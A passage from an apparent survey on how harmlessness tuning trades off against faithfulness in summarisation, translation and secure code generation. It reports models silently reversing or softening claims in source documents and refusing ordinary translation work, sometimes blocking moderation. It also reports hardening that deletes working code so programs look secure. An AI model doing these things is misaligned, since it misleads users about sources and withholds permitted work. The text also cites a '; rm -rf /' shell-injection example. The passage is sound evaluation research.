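After DPO, the gap on safety topics was 7.5 points smaller without the safety data, but the overall gap was only 1.6 points smaller because the gaps in the other groups widened. Safety topics make up 386 of the 940 pairs, so the smaller gap there lowers the overall gap by 3.1 points. The capability gap widened by 4.2 points, which adds back 1.1 points, and the wider gap on subjective topics adds back 0.4.

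The safety data therefore account for about a fifth of the final gap on safety topics. DPO raised that gap by 23.3 points with the safety data and by 18.0 points, from 14.9 to 32.9, without them. Zahraei and colleagues call safety supervision a primary driver of unfaithfulness on these topics. Their figures support a smaller role, with most of the gap coming from other training data or the pretrained model.

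Even the 7.5-point difference is uncertain. With 386 pairs, it is about two standard errors if the two models' results are independent, and this leaves out variation between training runs because each model was trained only once. The overall difference of 1.6 points is less than one standard error. Removing the data also lowered the average capability benchmark score from 64.3 to 59.1, so the filtered model was weaker in other ways too.

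Training for accuracy may explain some of the remainder. Zahraei and colleagues gave the Tulu 3 reward model pairs of responses to the FaithConflict documents, one faithful and one not. It scored the faithful response higher in 97.4% of pairs on subjective topics and 78.6% on safety topics, but in only 23.1% of pairs on plainly false statements of fact, such as the Sun orbiting the Earth. A model trained on this reward would learn to correct factual errors in its sources, even though they are harmless.

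*Rewired or Gated?* (2026) reports a related effect of general instruction tuning. In three model families, the tuned version was much more likely than the base version to reject a short false statement in its input and answer from memory. This is a fault in a summariser, although it is sensible behaviour in an assistant.

Zahraei and colleagues propose a more specific cause, which is that faithful summaries of objectionable sources appear as the rejected responses in the DPO data. They do not show that the data contain many such pairs. They also acknowledge that their evidence cannot separate the effect of the DPO algorithm from the effect of the preferences used in training. Training with PPO on the same preferences might have produced the same result.

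### Real posts about health

The FaithConflict documents are artificial. They describe a large study in general terms and leave out the data a real report would contain. One of Claude Sonnet's summaries included a remark that specific data were missing, so a strong model may treat the documents as less credible than the researchers intended. A real document is also unlikely to state that many institutions have confirmed a racial stereotype.

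To test less artificial text, the researchers gave seven models 328 Reddit posts containing health misinformation, averaging 38 words each. Between 37% and 46% of the direct summaries were unfaithful, but the failures were much milder. Hedging was the most common, at 23% to 34% of summaries, and silent reversals appeared in only two of 4,592 responses. Zahraei and colleagues suggest that informal posts assert their claims less forcefully, so the models soften the claims instead of reversing them.

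The design does not support treating the overall rates as a lower bound on how often alignment makes models unfaithful, as the paper does, because the posts have no matched versions with true claims. The judge counts phrases such as "claims" and "according to the document" as hedging, but a summariser might reasonably use them for any stranger's opinion on Reddit. Without accurate posts for comparison, nobody can tell how much of the hedging is a response to misinformation.

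The low rate of silent reversals is more informative because it suggests that a summariser of informal messages would have a rate far below the 46.9% from the artificial documents. It is weaker evidence about formal sources such as reports, legal filings or clinical notes.

### Prompts and new preference pairs

The easiest remedy is to give the model an instruction. The researchers told 15 models to report only what the document stated and to add no knowledge, opinion or judgement of their own. The table shows the percentage of opposing documents that several models summarised faithfully.

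| Model | Ordinary prompt | With the instruction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78.6 | 96.1 | +17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.6 | 86.8 | +17.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 66.7 | 75.5 | +8.8 |
| Tulu 3 8B (final) | 73.2 | 68.0 | −5.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 86.7 | 80.1 | −6.6 |

Ten models improved, one stayed the same and four became less faithful. Gemma's faithfulness on documents with claims about social groups fell from 86.9% to 60.6%. It had often reported the claim and added an open disclaimer, which counts as faithful. Its score fell because the instruction ruled out disclaimers and Gemma did not replace them all with plain reports. An instruction that forbids silent changes but permits a separate note might avoid this, although the researchers did not test one.

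Even the models that improved still reversed some claims. One document claimed that people with mental illness are inherently dangerous. GPT-4o, with the instruction in its prompt, summarised it as finding "no empirical evidence" for that claim.

The second remedy changes the preference data. Zahraei and colleagues trained the SFT version of Tulu 3 8B with DPO on 1,119 pairs in which the preferred response was a faithful summary of an opposing document. The resulting model had a FaithGap of 10.7 points, about half the 21.6 points of the released DPO model under the same prompt.

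This result looks less impressive beside the SFT model that the training started from. That model had a gap of only 6.3 points under the same prompt and summarised 88.4% of opposing documents faithfully, compared with 86.7% after DPO on the new pairs. The new pairs avoided most of the loss that ordinary DPO causes, but did not make the SFT model more faithful. If they replaced the usual preference data instead of adding to them, as the description suggests, some of the benefit may come from leaving those data out. The researchers did not run safety or capability tests on the new model, so it is unknown whether this remedy harms either.

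A third approach alters the model's internal activity while it writes. The researchers found a consistent difference between Gemma 3 27B's activations for opposing and confirming documents. Shifting the activations along a corresponding direction raised faithfulness from 76% to 93% on 100 documents, but the benefit collapsed when they doubled the best setting.

### Can the judge be trusted?

The judge was the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. In Narayanan's study, the same model's scores for news summaries matched experts' ratings only moderately well. Its task here was easier because it had a written rubric and the disputed claim was set out separately. Five people labelled 100 outputs without seeing the judge's answers. They agreed closely on which outputs were faithful (a kappa of 0.952, where 1 is perfect agreement), and the judge matched their majority decision on all 100.

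That is strong agreement on a narrow sample. Even with no disagreements in 100 cases, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 3%. The outputs also all came from one model, and the judge could make more mistakes on another model's wording.

The judge may be unreliable here because it has to accept correct reports of false claims. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested LLM judges on a similar problem. They gave each judge a question, an answer to grade and a reference answer that it had to treat as correct, then replaced some references with wrong ones. When the replacements were random answers of the same type, this same Qwen model's accuracy on science questions fell from 95.0% to 45.7%. When they were wrong but plausible, its accuracy fell from 91.0% to 74.5%. Judges often rejected answers that matched the reference. GPT-5's accuracy fell much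 less, from 97.6% to 95.3% with random references.

If the FaithConflict judge made the same mistake, it would mark faithful summaries of false claims as unfaithful and exaggerate the gap. However, its instructions included a warning that the claim might be false on purpose. It also passed 92.9% of the summaries of opposing documents that the 70B model wrote after SFT and before DPO, so it can have wrongly rejected at most about 7% of the faithful ones. That is too few to explain the drop to 65.5% after DPO, unless DPO also changed the wording in a way that made the judge reject more faithful summaries.

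In other studies, a judge's bias has been as large as the effect. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) asked nine open models to turn sets of true, false or fictional facts, mostly about Czech and Slovak subjects, into sentences. False facts lowered faithfulness by only 0.05 points on a five-point scale when rated by Kimi K3, the judge they trusted most among those they could afford, but by 0.18 points when rated by DeepSeek V4 Pro.

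Even the smaller figure may not reflect the models' behaviour. On a sample that people had also rated, Kimi's ratings were more generous than theirs by 0.35 points on true facts and 0.16 points on false ones. That difference of 0.19 is nearly four times the smaller figure. A matched-pair test therefore needs human labels for both halves of each pair and for both versions of the model.

These results also show that models do not distort every false statement. Many of the facts were too obscure for the models to recognise as true or false, so there was often little conflict between the source and what the models had learned. Similarly, in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026), four of five models followed a single source at least 94% of the time. *Task Matters* (2025) found that such conflicts do little harm in tasks that need little outside knowledge and much more in tasks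 that depend on it. Summarising should need little outside knowledge, so the large gaps on safety topics are harder to explain as ordinary reliance on memory.

### From general assistants to task-specific summarisers

All 22 models are general assistants, or earlier versions of them, trained on chat, mathematics and much else besides summarising. A dialogue summariser trained on thousands of faithful examples might stay closer to its source. But if it was fine-tuned from a general model, it might inherit the gap, because ordinary dialogues would rarely contain the claims the model disagrees with that are needed to correct it.

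The tuning differs too. Tuning a summariser only against toxicity may add no incentive to correct a document about vaccines, but it would add one to soften a customer's remark about a religious group. The closest evidence for the second case is the FaithConflict results on social bias, where the 70B Tulu model, after DPO, faithfully summarised only a third of the opposing documents about social groups.

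A developer can build a small set of matched pairs from the kind of input the summariser handles. For the delivery company, a customer might write in one email that the driver was late because he had stopped for lunch, and in the other that he was late because of his religion. If the first summary includes the customer's explanation and the second mentions only that the driver was late, the tuning may have taught the model to leave out prejudiced claims. The developer can run the same pairs through the model from before harmlessness tuning to see whether it already left them out.

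### Should a summariser repeat a dangerous falsehood?

FaithGap assumes that a summariser should report the source even when the source is wrong. But readers often see only the summary, and a parent who reads that a large study "confirmed" the safety of stomach sleeping could put a baby at risk. From that point of view, some of the behaviour that FaithGap counts as failure protects readers.

Zahraei and colleagues reply that the right behaviour depends on the request. A model should warn someone who asks whether to drink bleach, but when asked what a document claims, it should report the claim accurately. They object to changes that the reader cannot detect, not to open disagreement. Their metric counts a summary as fully faithful if it reports the claim accurately and separately notes that the claim contradicts established evidence, so the summariser can mention a danger without lowering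 its score.

This is a good answer to silent reversal, which protects people less than it seems to. A parent who reads the reversed summary gets sound advice about sleep, but believes a large study supports it when the document says the opposite. A moderator who uses summaries to find dangerous health claims would see nothing wrong and leave the document online.

The rubric is less convincing when applied to hedging. "A study claims that infants sleep most safely on their stomachs" reports the document's conclusion and leaves its truth open. Some editors would prefer that sentence to one with "confirmed". The rubric marks it as unfaithful because it weakens the source's certainty, and gives it the same score as a summary that reverses the claim.

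Claude Sonnet had the largest gap for direct summaries, but on safety topics it refused to summarise 46.6% of the opposing documents and silently reversed only 1.3%. Because readers can see a refusal, Claude's failures would be less harmful for most tasks than those of the Tulu model with a slightly smaller gap. Developers should report refusals and reversals separately and decide which their users can tolerate.

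### Models that follow absurd medical evidence

Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, found almost the opposite problem. They took 203 clinical questions, each with reports of the trials that answer it, and replaced the treatment under study with a made-up word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object such as a bowling ball, or a toxic substance such as heroin. This produced 809 altered questions. The models had to say whether the treatment raised an outcome, lowered it or made no difference, or whether the answer was uncertain.

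Nine models mostly followed the altered evidence, and none refused to answer. A prompt that urged scepticism helped only a little. Even with that prompt, replacing the real treatment raised the share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average in every model. When the replacement was a toxic substance, up to 80% of responses gave no sign that anything was wrong. One of the nine models was specialised in medicine, and it was no better at detecting the changes than the others.

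The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Both tested Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, whose gaps in FaithConflict were fairly small, at 7.2 and 11.6 points. The medical study did not test the models with the largest gaps. The claims also differ. A model's training data probably contains many rebuttals of the idea that vaccines alter DNA, but none of a trial that compares a bowling ball with a placebo. Tuning may teach models to resist familiar falsehoods without making them better at detecting unfamiliar ones.

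Mo and colleagues accept that faithfulness to a source is usually desirable, but think a model should question an implausible one, as a doctor would. A summary with an open disclaimer would satisfy both groups of researchers, because it reports the trial's result and warns the reader about it. Few models wrote one in either study. Gemma 3 27B added disclaimers most often, to 24.4% of its summaries of opposing documents on safety topics, while the Tulu models added none.

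## Translating text that contains abuse

A summariser may reasonably omit an insult because it has to leave out most of its source, but a translator doesn't have that freedom. *No Language Left Behind* (2022), which describes a Meta system covering about 200 languages, states that a translation should carry over any toxicity in the source and add none, and compares this with the faithfulness people expect of human translators.

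### Harmlessness as a difference

Under this rule, toxicity in a translation is a fault only if the source was clean, and removing toxicity that was in the source is also a fault.

| | Clean translation | Toxic translation |
|---|---|---|
| **Clean source** | Correct | Added toxicity |
| **Toxic source** | Deleted toxicity | Carried over |

Evaluators have to make this comparison sentence by sentence. Suppose 100 of 1,000 sentences are toxic, and a translator removes the toxicity from 30 of them but adds insults to 30 sentences that weren't toxic. The source and the translation then both contain 100 toxic sentences, even though 60 translations are wrong.

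Most research has measured only the toxic language that translation adds. In *Toxicity in Multilingual Machine Translation at Scale*, Costa-jussà, Smith and colleagues (2022) used a Meta model to translate 472,991 English sentences from the HolisticBias dataset, such as "I am a disabled parent", into 164 languages. None of the English sentences contained a word on the researchers' English list of toxic terms. Depending on the language, between 0% and 5% of the translations contained a listed toxic word, and the rate was below 1% in all but 13 languages. In one case, "a gangly child" became a Catalan insult meaning roughly "bastard".

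Correcting that mistake makes the translation both less harmful and more faithful, so this half of the rule involves no trade-off. Harmlessness tuning is more likely to make translations less faithful in the other half, where a model deletes or softens abuse that belongs in the translation.

Deletions are also harder to count. In a test for *No Language Left Behind*, the word lists caught 71% of toxic comments in English but only 23% on average in other languages. The non-English comments were machine translations, so translation may have removed some of the toxicity before the lists were applied. Either way, a list that misses most abuse can't reliably measure how much of it a translator has removed.

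### ReSeTOX

Two methods from 2023 were designed to stop translation models from adding toxicity, without retraining them. *ReSeTOX* (García Gilabert, Escolano and Costa-jussà, 2023) changed the model's attention while it was writing. Attention determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. For every earlier token, the model stores a key, which helps set the token's weight, and a value, which holds the information the token contributes.

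The model uses beam search, so it has several partial translations in progress. ReSeTOX then works as follows:

1. A toxicity classifier checks the partial translation.
2. If the classifier finds toxicity, the method calculates a loss over the most likely next tokens.
3. It adjusts the stored keys and values once, in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. The model scores the possible next tokens again, and the search continues.

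The loss balances toxicity against faithfulness:

$$L=\alpha\Big(-\sum_k p'_k\log\theta_k\Big)+(1-\alpha)\sum_k p'_k\log\frac{p'_k}{p_k}$$

Here *p<sub>k</sub>* is the old probability of token *k*, *p′<sub>k</sub>* is the new one, and θ<sub>k</sub> is a target that is higher for less toxic tokens. The second sum is a KL divergence, as in PPO, and α sets the balance between the two sums.

One of the test sentences mentions "a stinky guy". The original French translation used the swear word *putain* instead of *puant*, "stinking". Suppose the model gave *putain* a probability of 0.6 and *puant* 0.4, and the classifier gave them toxicity scores of 1 and 0. The targets θ are then 0.27 and 0.73. Swapping the two probabilities lowers the toxicity term from 0.91 to 0.71 and raises the faithfulness term from 0 to 0.08. With α at 0.5, the total loss falls from 0.46 to 0.40, so tuning would shift probability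 towards *puant*.

ReSeTOX reduced added toxicity by an average of 57% across 164 languages. Translations of ordinary sentences from the FLORES-200 test set kept 99.5% of their BLEU score, but they contained almost no added toxicity to remove. For the HolisticBias sentences whose translations had gained toxicity, García Gilabert and colleagues used a model called LaBSE to compare the meaning of each translation with its source. In six languages, the similarity fell to about 94% or 95% of its earlier value. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the loss is concentrated in the sentences that the method changed.

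Some corrections restored the right word, as with *puant*, but others removed the offence without recovering the meaning. The original Spanish translation of "dreadlocked grandfathers" was a vulgar phrase, which ReSeTOX changed to "daring grandfathers". The original Catalan translation of "shaggy veteran" contained an obscenity, and the corrected version was just "a veteran".

### MinTox

Costa-jussà, Dale and colleagues (2023), in *Added Toxicity Mitigation at Inference Time for Multimodal and Massively Multilingual Translation*, introduced a simpler method called MinTox. Unlike ReSeTOX, it checks the source before it changes anything:

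1. Translate the sentence normally.
2. Look for listed toxic words in the translation. If there are none, keep it.
3. Otherwise, look for toxic words in the source. If there are any, keep the translation.
4. If the source is clean, ban the toxic words that appeared and translate the sentence again.

The table compares the two methods on the same translation model. BLASER 2.0-QE is a learned metric that estimates quality from the source and translation, without a human reference.

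| Method | Toxic translations, FLORES | BLEU, FLORES | Toxic translations, HolisticBias | BLASER 2.0-QE, HolisticBias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.592% | 17.96 | 0.407% | 3.99 |
| ReSeTOX | 0.585% | 16.59 | 0.232% | 3.33 |
| MinTox | 0.033% | 17.29 | 0.030% | 3.73 |

MinTox removed over 90% of the detected toxicity on both test sets and lowered BLEU by 0.67 points. ReSeTOX removed 43% on HolisticBias and almost none on FLORES, and lowered BLEU by 1.37 points. If the BLEU scores cover every sentence, even MinTox's drop is too large to come only from rewriting at most 0.6% of the translations, so part of it probably has another cause. In speech translation from English into text, MinTox lowered BLEU only from 22.31 to 22.28.

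A native speaker also checked speech translations that the word lists had flagged. MinTox reduced the number of toxic translations from 231 to 22 in Catalan and from 826 to 76 in Spanish. The lists missed 17 of the remaining 76 in Spanish, so the automatic count slightly overstated the improvement. Some banned words still appeared because the ban covered only one way of splitting them into tokens.

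*Seamless* (2023) reports that Meta put this kind of mitigation into its speech translation systems. Its safeguard for faithful translation depends on recognising abuse in the source. If a customer misspells an insult and the translator corrects the spelling, MinTox may detect a toxic word in the translation but not in the source, and would then remove the customer's insult.

### What these methods show about tuning

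Neither method changes the model's parameters, so their results don't measure an alignment tax from tuning. MinTox changes only translations in which it detects added toxicity, whereas tuning can change any translation, including those of abusive sources, which these tests did not cover. Still, the results show that a developer can remove most added toxicity without tuning, so MinTox is a useful baseline. A tuned translator that softens real abuse and adds at least as much toxicity as MinTox would be a poor choice.

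Changes to the training data are more like tuning. The *No Language Left Behind* team removed pairs of sentences in which one side had at least two more toxic words than the other. They kept pairs with matching toxicity because the model needs them to learn how to translate abuse. With this and other filters, the number of toxic words fell from 33 to 22 in English-to-Samoan translations, where quality rose slightly, but rose from 14 to 22 in translations into Venetian. The tests used ordinary sentences, so they don't show whether the filtered models translated abuse better or worse.

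### BLEU and COMET

BLEU is the translation counterpart of ROUGE. It measures what share of a translation's single words, pairs, triples and sequences of four also occur in a human reference. If these shares are *p*<sub>1</sub> to *p*<sub>4</sub>, then

$$\text{BLEU}=B\,(p_1p_2p_3p_4)^{1/4}$$

*B* is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference and equals 1 in the examples below. Researchers usually pool the counts over a whole test set and multiply the result by 100.

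Suppose the angry customer wrote to the delivery company in another language, and the reference translation of the threat is "If I don't get it I'm coming to the depot to break his jaw." The table shows scores for two possible translations, ignoring punctuation and counting each contraction as one word.

| Translation | *p*<sub>1</sub> | *p*<sub>2</sub> | *p*<sub>3</sub> | *p*<sub>4</sub> | BLEU |
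|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "If I don't get it I'm coming to the depot to speak to him." | 11/14 | 10/13 | 9/12 | 8/11 | 75.8 |
| "If I don't get it I'll come to the depot and break his jaw." | 11/14 | 8/13 | 5/12 | 2/11 | 43.7 |

The softened translation scores far higher than the accurate one because its wording follows the reference until the last three words.

COMET is a neural model that takes the source, the translation and the reference as input and predicts the score a human would give. It is trained on past human ratings, so it can detect when two differently worded sentences mean the same thing. A related model, COMET-Kiwi, works without a reference.

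COMET scores can still fail to reflect softened language. In *When the Gold Standard isn't Necessarily Standard*, Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2025) tested translations of social media posts. In one French post, the writer used a crude expression to complain about being woken up. Google's Gemma 2 model translated it as "a rough awakening", which scored 72.70. When prompted to keep profanity, the model wrote "a shitty wake-up", which scored 73.02. The researchers treat differences below 0.5 as negligible, so the two translations count as equally good under COMET.

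The human translators of all four datasets in the study had kept open profanity, so the reference translations were closer to the cruder version. But asking a model to keep profanity, as a fix for deleted toxicity, can also lead it to add toxicity. Gemma sometimes responded by inserting swear words that weren't in the source text.

### How an average hides the loss

Abuse is rare in most test sets, which makes the problem worse. If a share *w* of the sentences is abusive, the alignment tax on the average score is

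$$\text{tax}_{\text{all}}=w\,\text{tax}_{\text{abusive}}+(1-w)\,\text{tax}_{\text{ordinary}}$$

Take an invented test set of 990 ordinary posts and 10 abusive ones, scored with a metric such as COMET.

| Version of the translator | Ordinary posts | Abusive posts | All posts | Tax on the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 85.0 | 80.0 | 84.95 | – |
| Softens abuse | 85.0 | 60.0 | 84.75 | 0.20 |
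| Softens abuse, slightly better elsewhere | 85.3 | 60.0 | 85.05 | −0.10 |
| Refuses all abuse, scored as zero | 85.0 | 0.0 | 84.15 | 0.80 |

If abusive posts make up 1% of the test set, a loss of 20 points on them lowers the average by only 0.2, and a slightly larger gain on the other posts raises the average overall. Even if the translator refuses every abusive post, the average falls by less than one point. As with minority dialects, a developer needs a separate score for abusive sources and enough of them to make that score reliable. Someone who reads the language should also check whether each insult or threat has kept its force.

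### Refusal to translate

Refusals are easier to measure than softening in a translation. Nishimwe and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 3% of requests to translate a set of French posts, and up to 8% when they added detailed instructions, including one to keep profanity. Tower, a model built on Llama 2 and tuned specifically for translation, did not behave this way.

Even ordinary text can trigger a refusal. *MultiSlav* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 returned nothing for 0.55% of translations from a standard test set, and Google's PaLM 2 for 0.12%. One model translated "When the official arrived, the apartment exploded" into Polish, but its filter blocked the same sentence in Czech. In an example from *Safety Tax*, a reasoning model trained on refusals refused to translate a swear word into Spanish.

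These failures matter most when another system depends on the translation. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), by researchers at Meta and two universities, studied such a system in 17 languages. A translator turned posts into English, and an English classifier scored them for toxicity. This helps in languages that have no good classifier of their own. In 13 of 16 languages, translating first with the best combination of translator and classifier beat the best available classifier that had not been trained on similar data.

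The researchers measured detection with AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen toxic post scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Translation raised the best AUC from 0.64 to 0.85 in Ukrainian and from 0.69 to 0.79 in Portuguese.

A refusal damages this system because the classifier scores the polite English refusal instead of the abusive post. Suppose AUC is 0.90 when the model translates everything. If it refuses 8% of toxic posts, and the refusals score below every harmless post, AUC falls to 0.92 × 0.90, or about 0.83. AUC would fall further if the model refused the most blatant posts, which the classifier would otherwise have caught easily.

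To reduce refusals, the Meta team gave Llama 3.1 8B further SFT on translation examples, and refusals fell in all 17 languages. People then checked samples in five languages where an automatic detector had marked the original model's output as a refusal. All the Thai and German samples were real refusals, but only 40% of the Levantine Arabic ones were, so automatic refusal rates need checking too. The retrained model translated every post in these samples.

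With the same English classifier, AUC rose in 11 of the 17 languages, mostly those with plenty of training text. In Turkish, the best system used the retrained model and had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.94 for a classifier trained on similar Turkish data. Some of the improvement may have come from better translations rather than fewer refusals, because the extra training affected both.

The results were less encouraging in languages with little training text, where the researchers warn that translation tuning can harm detection. The evidence is weak for Hindi, Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu, where even the best system that used translation had an AUC of 0.44 to 0.49. Scores below 0.5 suggest a problem with the classifier or the labels, which would hide any effect of the translator.

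A developer can also avoid refusals by sending abusive text to a different translator. *Aligning Large Language Models to Low-Resource Languages through LLM-Based Selective Translation* (2025) describes a team that needed unsafe examples in another language to teach a model to refuse them. Language models often would not translate such text, so the team used a safety classifier to identify it and sent the flagged examples, about 5% of the data, to Google's conventional translation service. The classifier can miss some cases, but this method does not change the main model's safety training.

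### Should a translator ever decline?

In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) argue that a translator should not process everything. They cite a professional code that requires human translators to turn down material that could harm the public. Their main example is a set of instructions for building a nuclear bomb. A model that would never write such instructions may translate them on request, making them available to new readers.

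Chu and colleagues tested nine models on 1,357 harmful texts, written by a model without safety training, and paired each text with nine ordinary tasks. Translation into Chinese produced harmful output for 51% of the texts on average, more than any other task. The figure reached 96% for Qwen3. They suggest that safety training contains few relevant examples. They looked at 500 entries from a large public set of preference data and found none resembling a request to translate harmful text.

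Their measure counts a faithful translation of a harmful text as a failure, whereas *No Language Left Behind* would count it as a success. Some of the remaining 49% are refusals, but others may be softened translations or harmful translations that the automatic classifier missed. Llama 3 had the lowest rate across the nine tasks, at 4%. Refusals by the closely related Llama 3.1 disrupted toxicity detection in the Meta study, so the same tendency can look like a strength or a defect depending on the test.

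The case for declining is strongest when the translation gives someone a dangerous ability. A bomb manual is as useful in translation as in the original. The reader of a translated insult or threat, however, is often the target or someone trying to protect the target. Chu and colleagues' dataset includes both kinds of text, and their overall figures do not separate them. The models were most cautious with hate speech, which led to harmful output in 0.9 of the nine tasks on average, compared with 4.8 for graphic violence. A moderator looking for hate speech would therefore run into this caution more often than one looking for violent content.

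A translator used for moderation should translate everything, including the abuse. Moderators are few, they expect abuse, and they can't act on a threat they never see. The depot manager is in the same position. News monitoring needs faithful translation too. The GDELT Project's *Discrimination, Bias & Western Utopia In LLM-Based Machine Translation* argues that models most often refuse to translate reports about discrimination, minorities and non-Western religions. A monitoring service that lost those articles would give its users a distorted picture of the news.

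Publishing a translation is different because it can bring abuse or dangerous instructions to a much larger audience. The translation model still doesn't have to refuse, because a platform can translate a post faithfully, run a classifier on the result, and then decide whether to publish it, hold it for review or add a warning. This also gives the reviewer an accurate translation. When a general assistant gives its translation straight to the user, there may be no later check, so there is more reason for it to decline to translate a weapons manual.

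Chu and colleagues want the model to stop and report the problem, and the Meta researchers want it to translate accurately. Neither side supports softening abuse without telling the user. A model that declines to translate a passage should mark it clearly, so that the user can send it to another system or a human translator.

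## Code models tuned to avoid security flaws

Someone has to read both versions of a translated threat to tell whether it has kept its force. Code is easier to check because a computer can run it and compare the results with the right answers. The harm here is a vulnerability, a flaw that an attacker could exploit. Training a model to avoid such flaws stretches the term "harmlessness tuning", since the code isn't offensive. But the trade-off between harmlessness and task performance is the same, and developers can measure both on the same code.

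*DEEPGUARD* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) gives a typical example of a vulnerability. A web application receives a folder name from a user and lists the folder's contents. A model may write code that pastes the name into a command and sends it to the operating system's shell. If the user adds `; rm -rf /` to the name, the shell also runs that second command, which deletes files. A safe version passes the name as a separate argument, which the shell never interprets. Code that does nothing would also pass a security scan.

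### Security and function on the same program

Researchers call methods that make a model's code more secure "hardening". They had usually tested security and correctness on different tasks. They tested security by running a scanner called CodeQL on programs written for risky tasks, most of which had no tests to check whether the programs worked. They tested correctness with general benchmarks such as HumanEval, whose problems are so simple that almost every solution is secure. A model that wrote empty functions for the risky tasks and good code for the simple ones would have scored well on both security and correctness.

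Dai, Xu and Tao (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of LLM Secure Code Generation*, closed this gap by checking whether the same programs were secure and worked correctly. They used 2,341 Python tasks from two datasets, BigCodeBench and SecCodePLT, and had a language model write the tests missing from SecCodePLT. They applied four hardening methods to open models with 1 billion to 16 billion parameters, and one of those methods to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o.

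| Method | Where it acts | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | Training | Learns from code with and without vulnerabilities |
| SafeCoder | Training | Learns from similar data through instruction tuning |
| CodeGuard+ | Decoding and prompt | Favours tokens that lead to secure code, and adds security advice to the prompt |
| PromSec | Prompt | Scans the program, repairs it with another model and uses the result to write a better prompt |

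Only SVEN and SafeCoder use tuning, so only their losses are alignment taxes in the strict sense. The other two show whether a developer could avoid the tax without changing the model's parameters.

### How working programs broke

The next table tracks the programs that DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite wrote for BigCodeBench before hardening. The published percentages imply that 146 worked but had a security flaw, and 222 worked and were secure.

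| Method | Flawed programs that became secure but stopped working | Secure programs that stayed secure but stopped working |
|---|---|---|
| SVEN | 69 of 146 (47%) | 132 of 222 (59%) |
| SafeCoder | 20 of 146 (14%) | 63 of 222 (28%) |
| CodeGuard+ | 31 of 146 (21%) | 88 of 222 (40%) |
| PromSec | 63 of 146 (43%) | 155 of 222 (70%) |

The results in the last column are more worrying, because those programs had no security flaws to fix. The damage also depended on the model. SafeCoder broke 21% of the secure working programs from Qwen2.5-Coder and 84% of those from Mistral.

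These counts overstate the net loss because they cover only programs that worked before hardening. They include any failures due to random variation as damage and leave out programs that began to work after hardening. But the loss is real, since the overall pass rate also fell for most combinations of model and method.

Dai and colleagues read the 183 programs in the middle column to see what had gone wrong. In 143 of them, or 78%, the method had simply removed the vulnerable code. Nine had nothing to do with the task, and eight were nonsense, such as the word "task" repeated over and over. Fifteen had other faults, such as a missing import. The last eight still had a flaw the scanners missed.

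One task asked for a function that creates files containing random numbers. The original program passed every test but would have let an attacker write outside the intended folder. After CodeGuard+, only the import statements and the function's opening line were left, so the program looked secure but could no longer create the files.

### Four measures and a ten-program example

Suppose a model writes *n* programs. Of these, *c* pass all their tests, *s* have no detected flaw, and *b* do both. Then

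$$\text{pass@1}=\frac{c}{n}\qquad \text{secure rate}=\frac{s}{n}\qquad \text{SecurePass@1}=\frac{b}{n}\qquad \text{security given correctness}=\frac{b}{c}$$

The "1" means that the model gets one attempt. More generally, pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts works, which researchers estimate from *n* programs for the same task as

$$\text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

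and then average over tasks. SecurePass@*k* replaces *c* with *b*.

In the following invented example, a model writes ten programs before tuning and ten after it.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Works, secure | 4 | 3 |
| Works, flawed | 4 | 1 |
| Broken, secure | 0 | 6 |
| Broken, flawed | 2 | 0 |
| **pass@1** | 80% | 40% |
| **Secure rate** | 40% | 90% |
| **SecurePass@1** | 40% | 30% |
| **Security given correctness** | 50% | 75% |

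The secure rate more than doubles, but the model produces fewer programs that are both correct and secure. The percentage of correct programs that are secure also rises, because it excludes the programs that stopped working.

SecurePass@1 equals pass@1 multiplied by security given correctness, so tuning that lowers pass@1 improves SecurePass@1 only if security given correctness rises by a larger factor than pass@1 falls. Huang and colleagues report that SafeCoder raised the secure rate of the 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder from 78.0% to 87.0% but lowered pass@1 from 91.0% to 63.9%. Security given correctness rose to 1.08 times its old value while pass@1 fell to 0.70 times its old value, so SecurePass@1 fell from 69.6% to 52.7%.

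Another weakness of the secure rate is that researchers often leave out duplicates and programs that don't compile when they calculate it. Suppose a model writes 100 different programs, 60 secure and 40 flawed. If tuning makes 20 of the flawed programs fail to compile, the secure rate rises from 60% to 75%, even though the number of secure programs is still 60.

### What a combined score hides

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Model Editing for Secure Code Generation*, combine the secure rate *R* and pass@1, written *P*, in a harmonic mean:

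$$H=\frac{2RP}{R+P}$$

This penalises a model that does well on one measure and badly on the other. But it uses only the two totals, so it doesn't reflect whether the secure programs are the ones that work. If half of a model's programs are secure and half work, *H* is 0.50 whether the two halves are the same programs or have none in common. In the ten-program example, *H* rises from 0.53 to 0.55 while SecurePass@1 falls. Sun and colleagues' main results have no overlap to measure, because the secure rate comes from one set of tasks and pass@1 comes from another, HumanEval.

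The harmonic mean also treats a secure rate of 90% with a pass@1 of 40% as equal to the reverse. Most developers would not.

SecurePass@1 accounts for the overlap, but it counts a broken program and a working program with a flaw as equally bad. A developer who runs the tests will notice the broken one, but the flawed one may go into use. In the example, tuning cut working but flawed programs from four to one, and a bank might think that worth the loss of one good program. The table's four counts show this trade-off, which is lost in any single score.

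Dai and colleagues propose a score called SAFE that gives partial credit for nearly working code. A flawed program scores zero. A secure program that passes a share *q* of its tests scores

$$\frac{e^{q}-1}{e-1}$$

which is 1 if it passes them all and 0.38 if it passes half. For GPT-4o on the SecCodePLT tasks, PromSec lowered SecurePass@1 from 4.0% to 3.5% but raised SAFE from 0.107 to 0.123. The choice of score can therefore decide whether a method seems to help.

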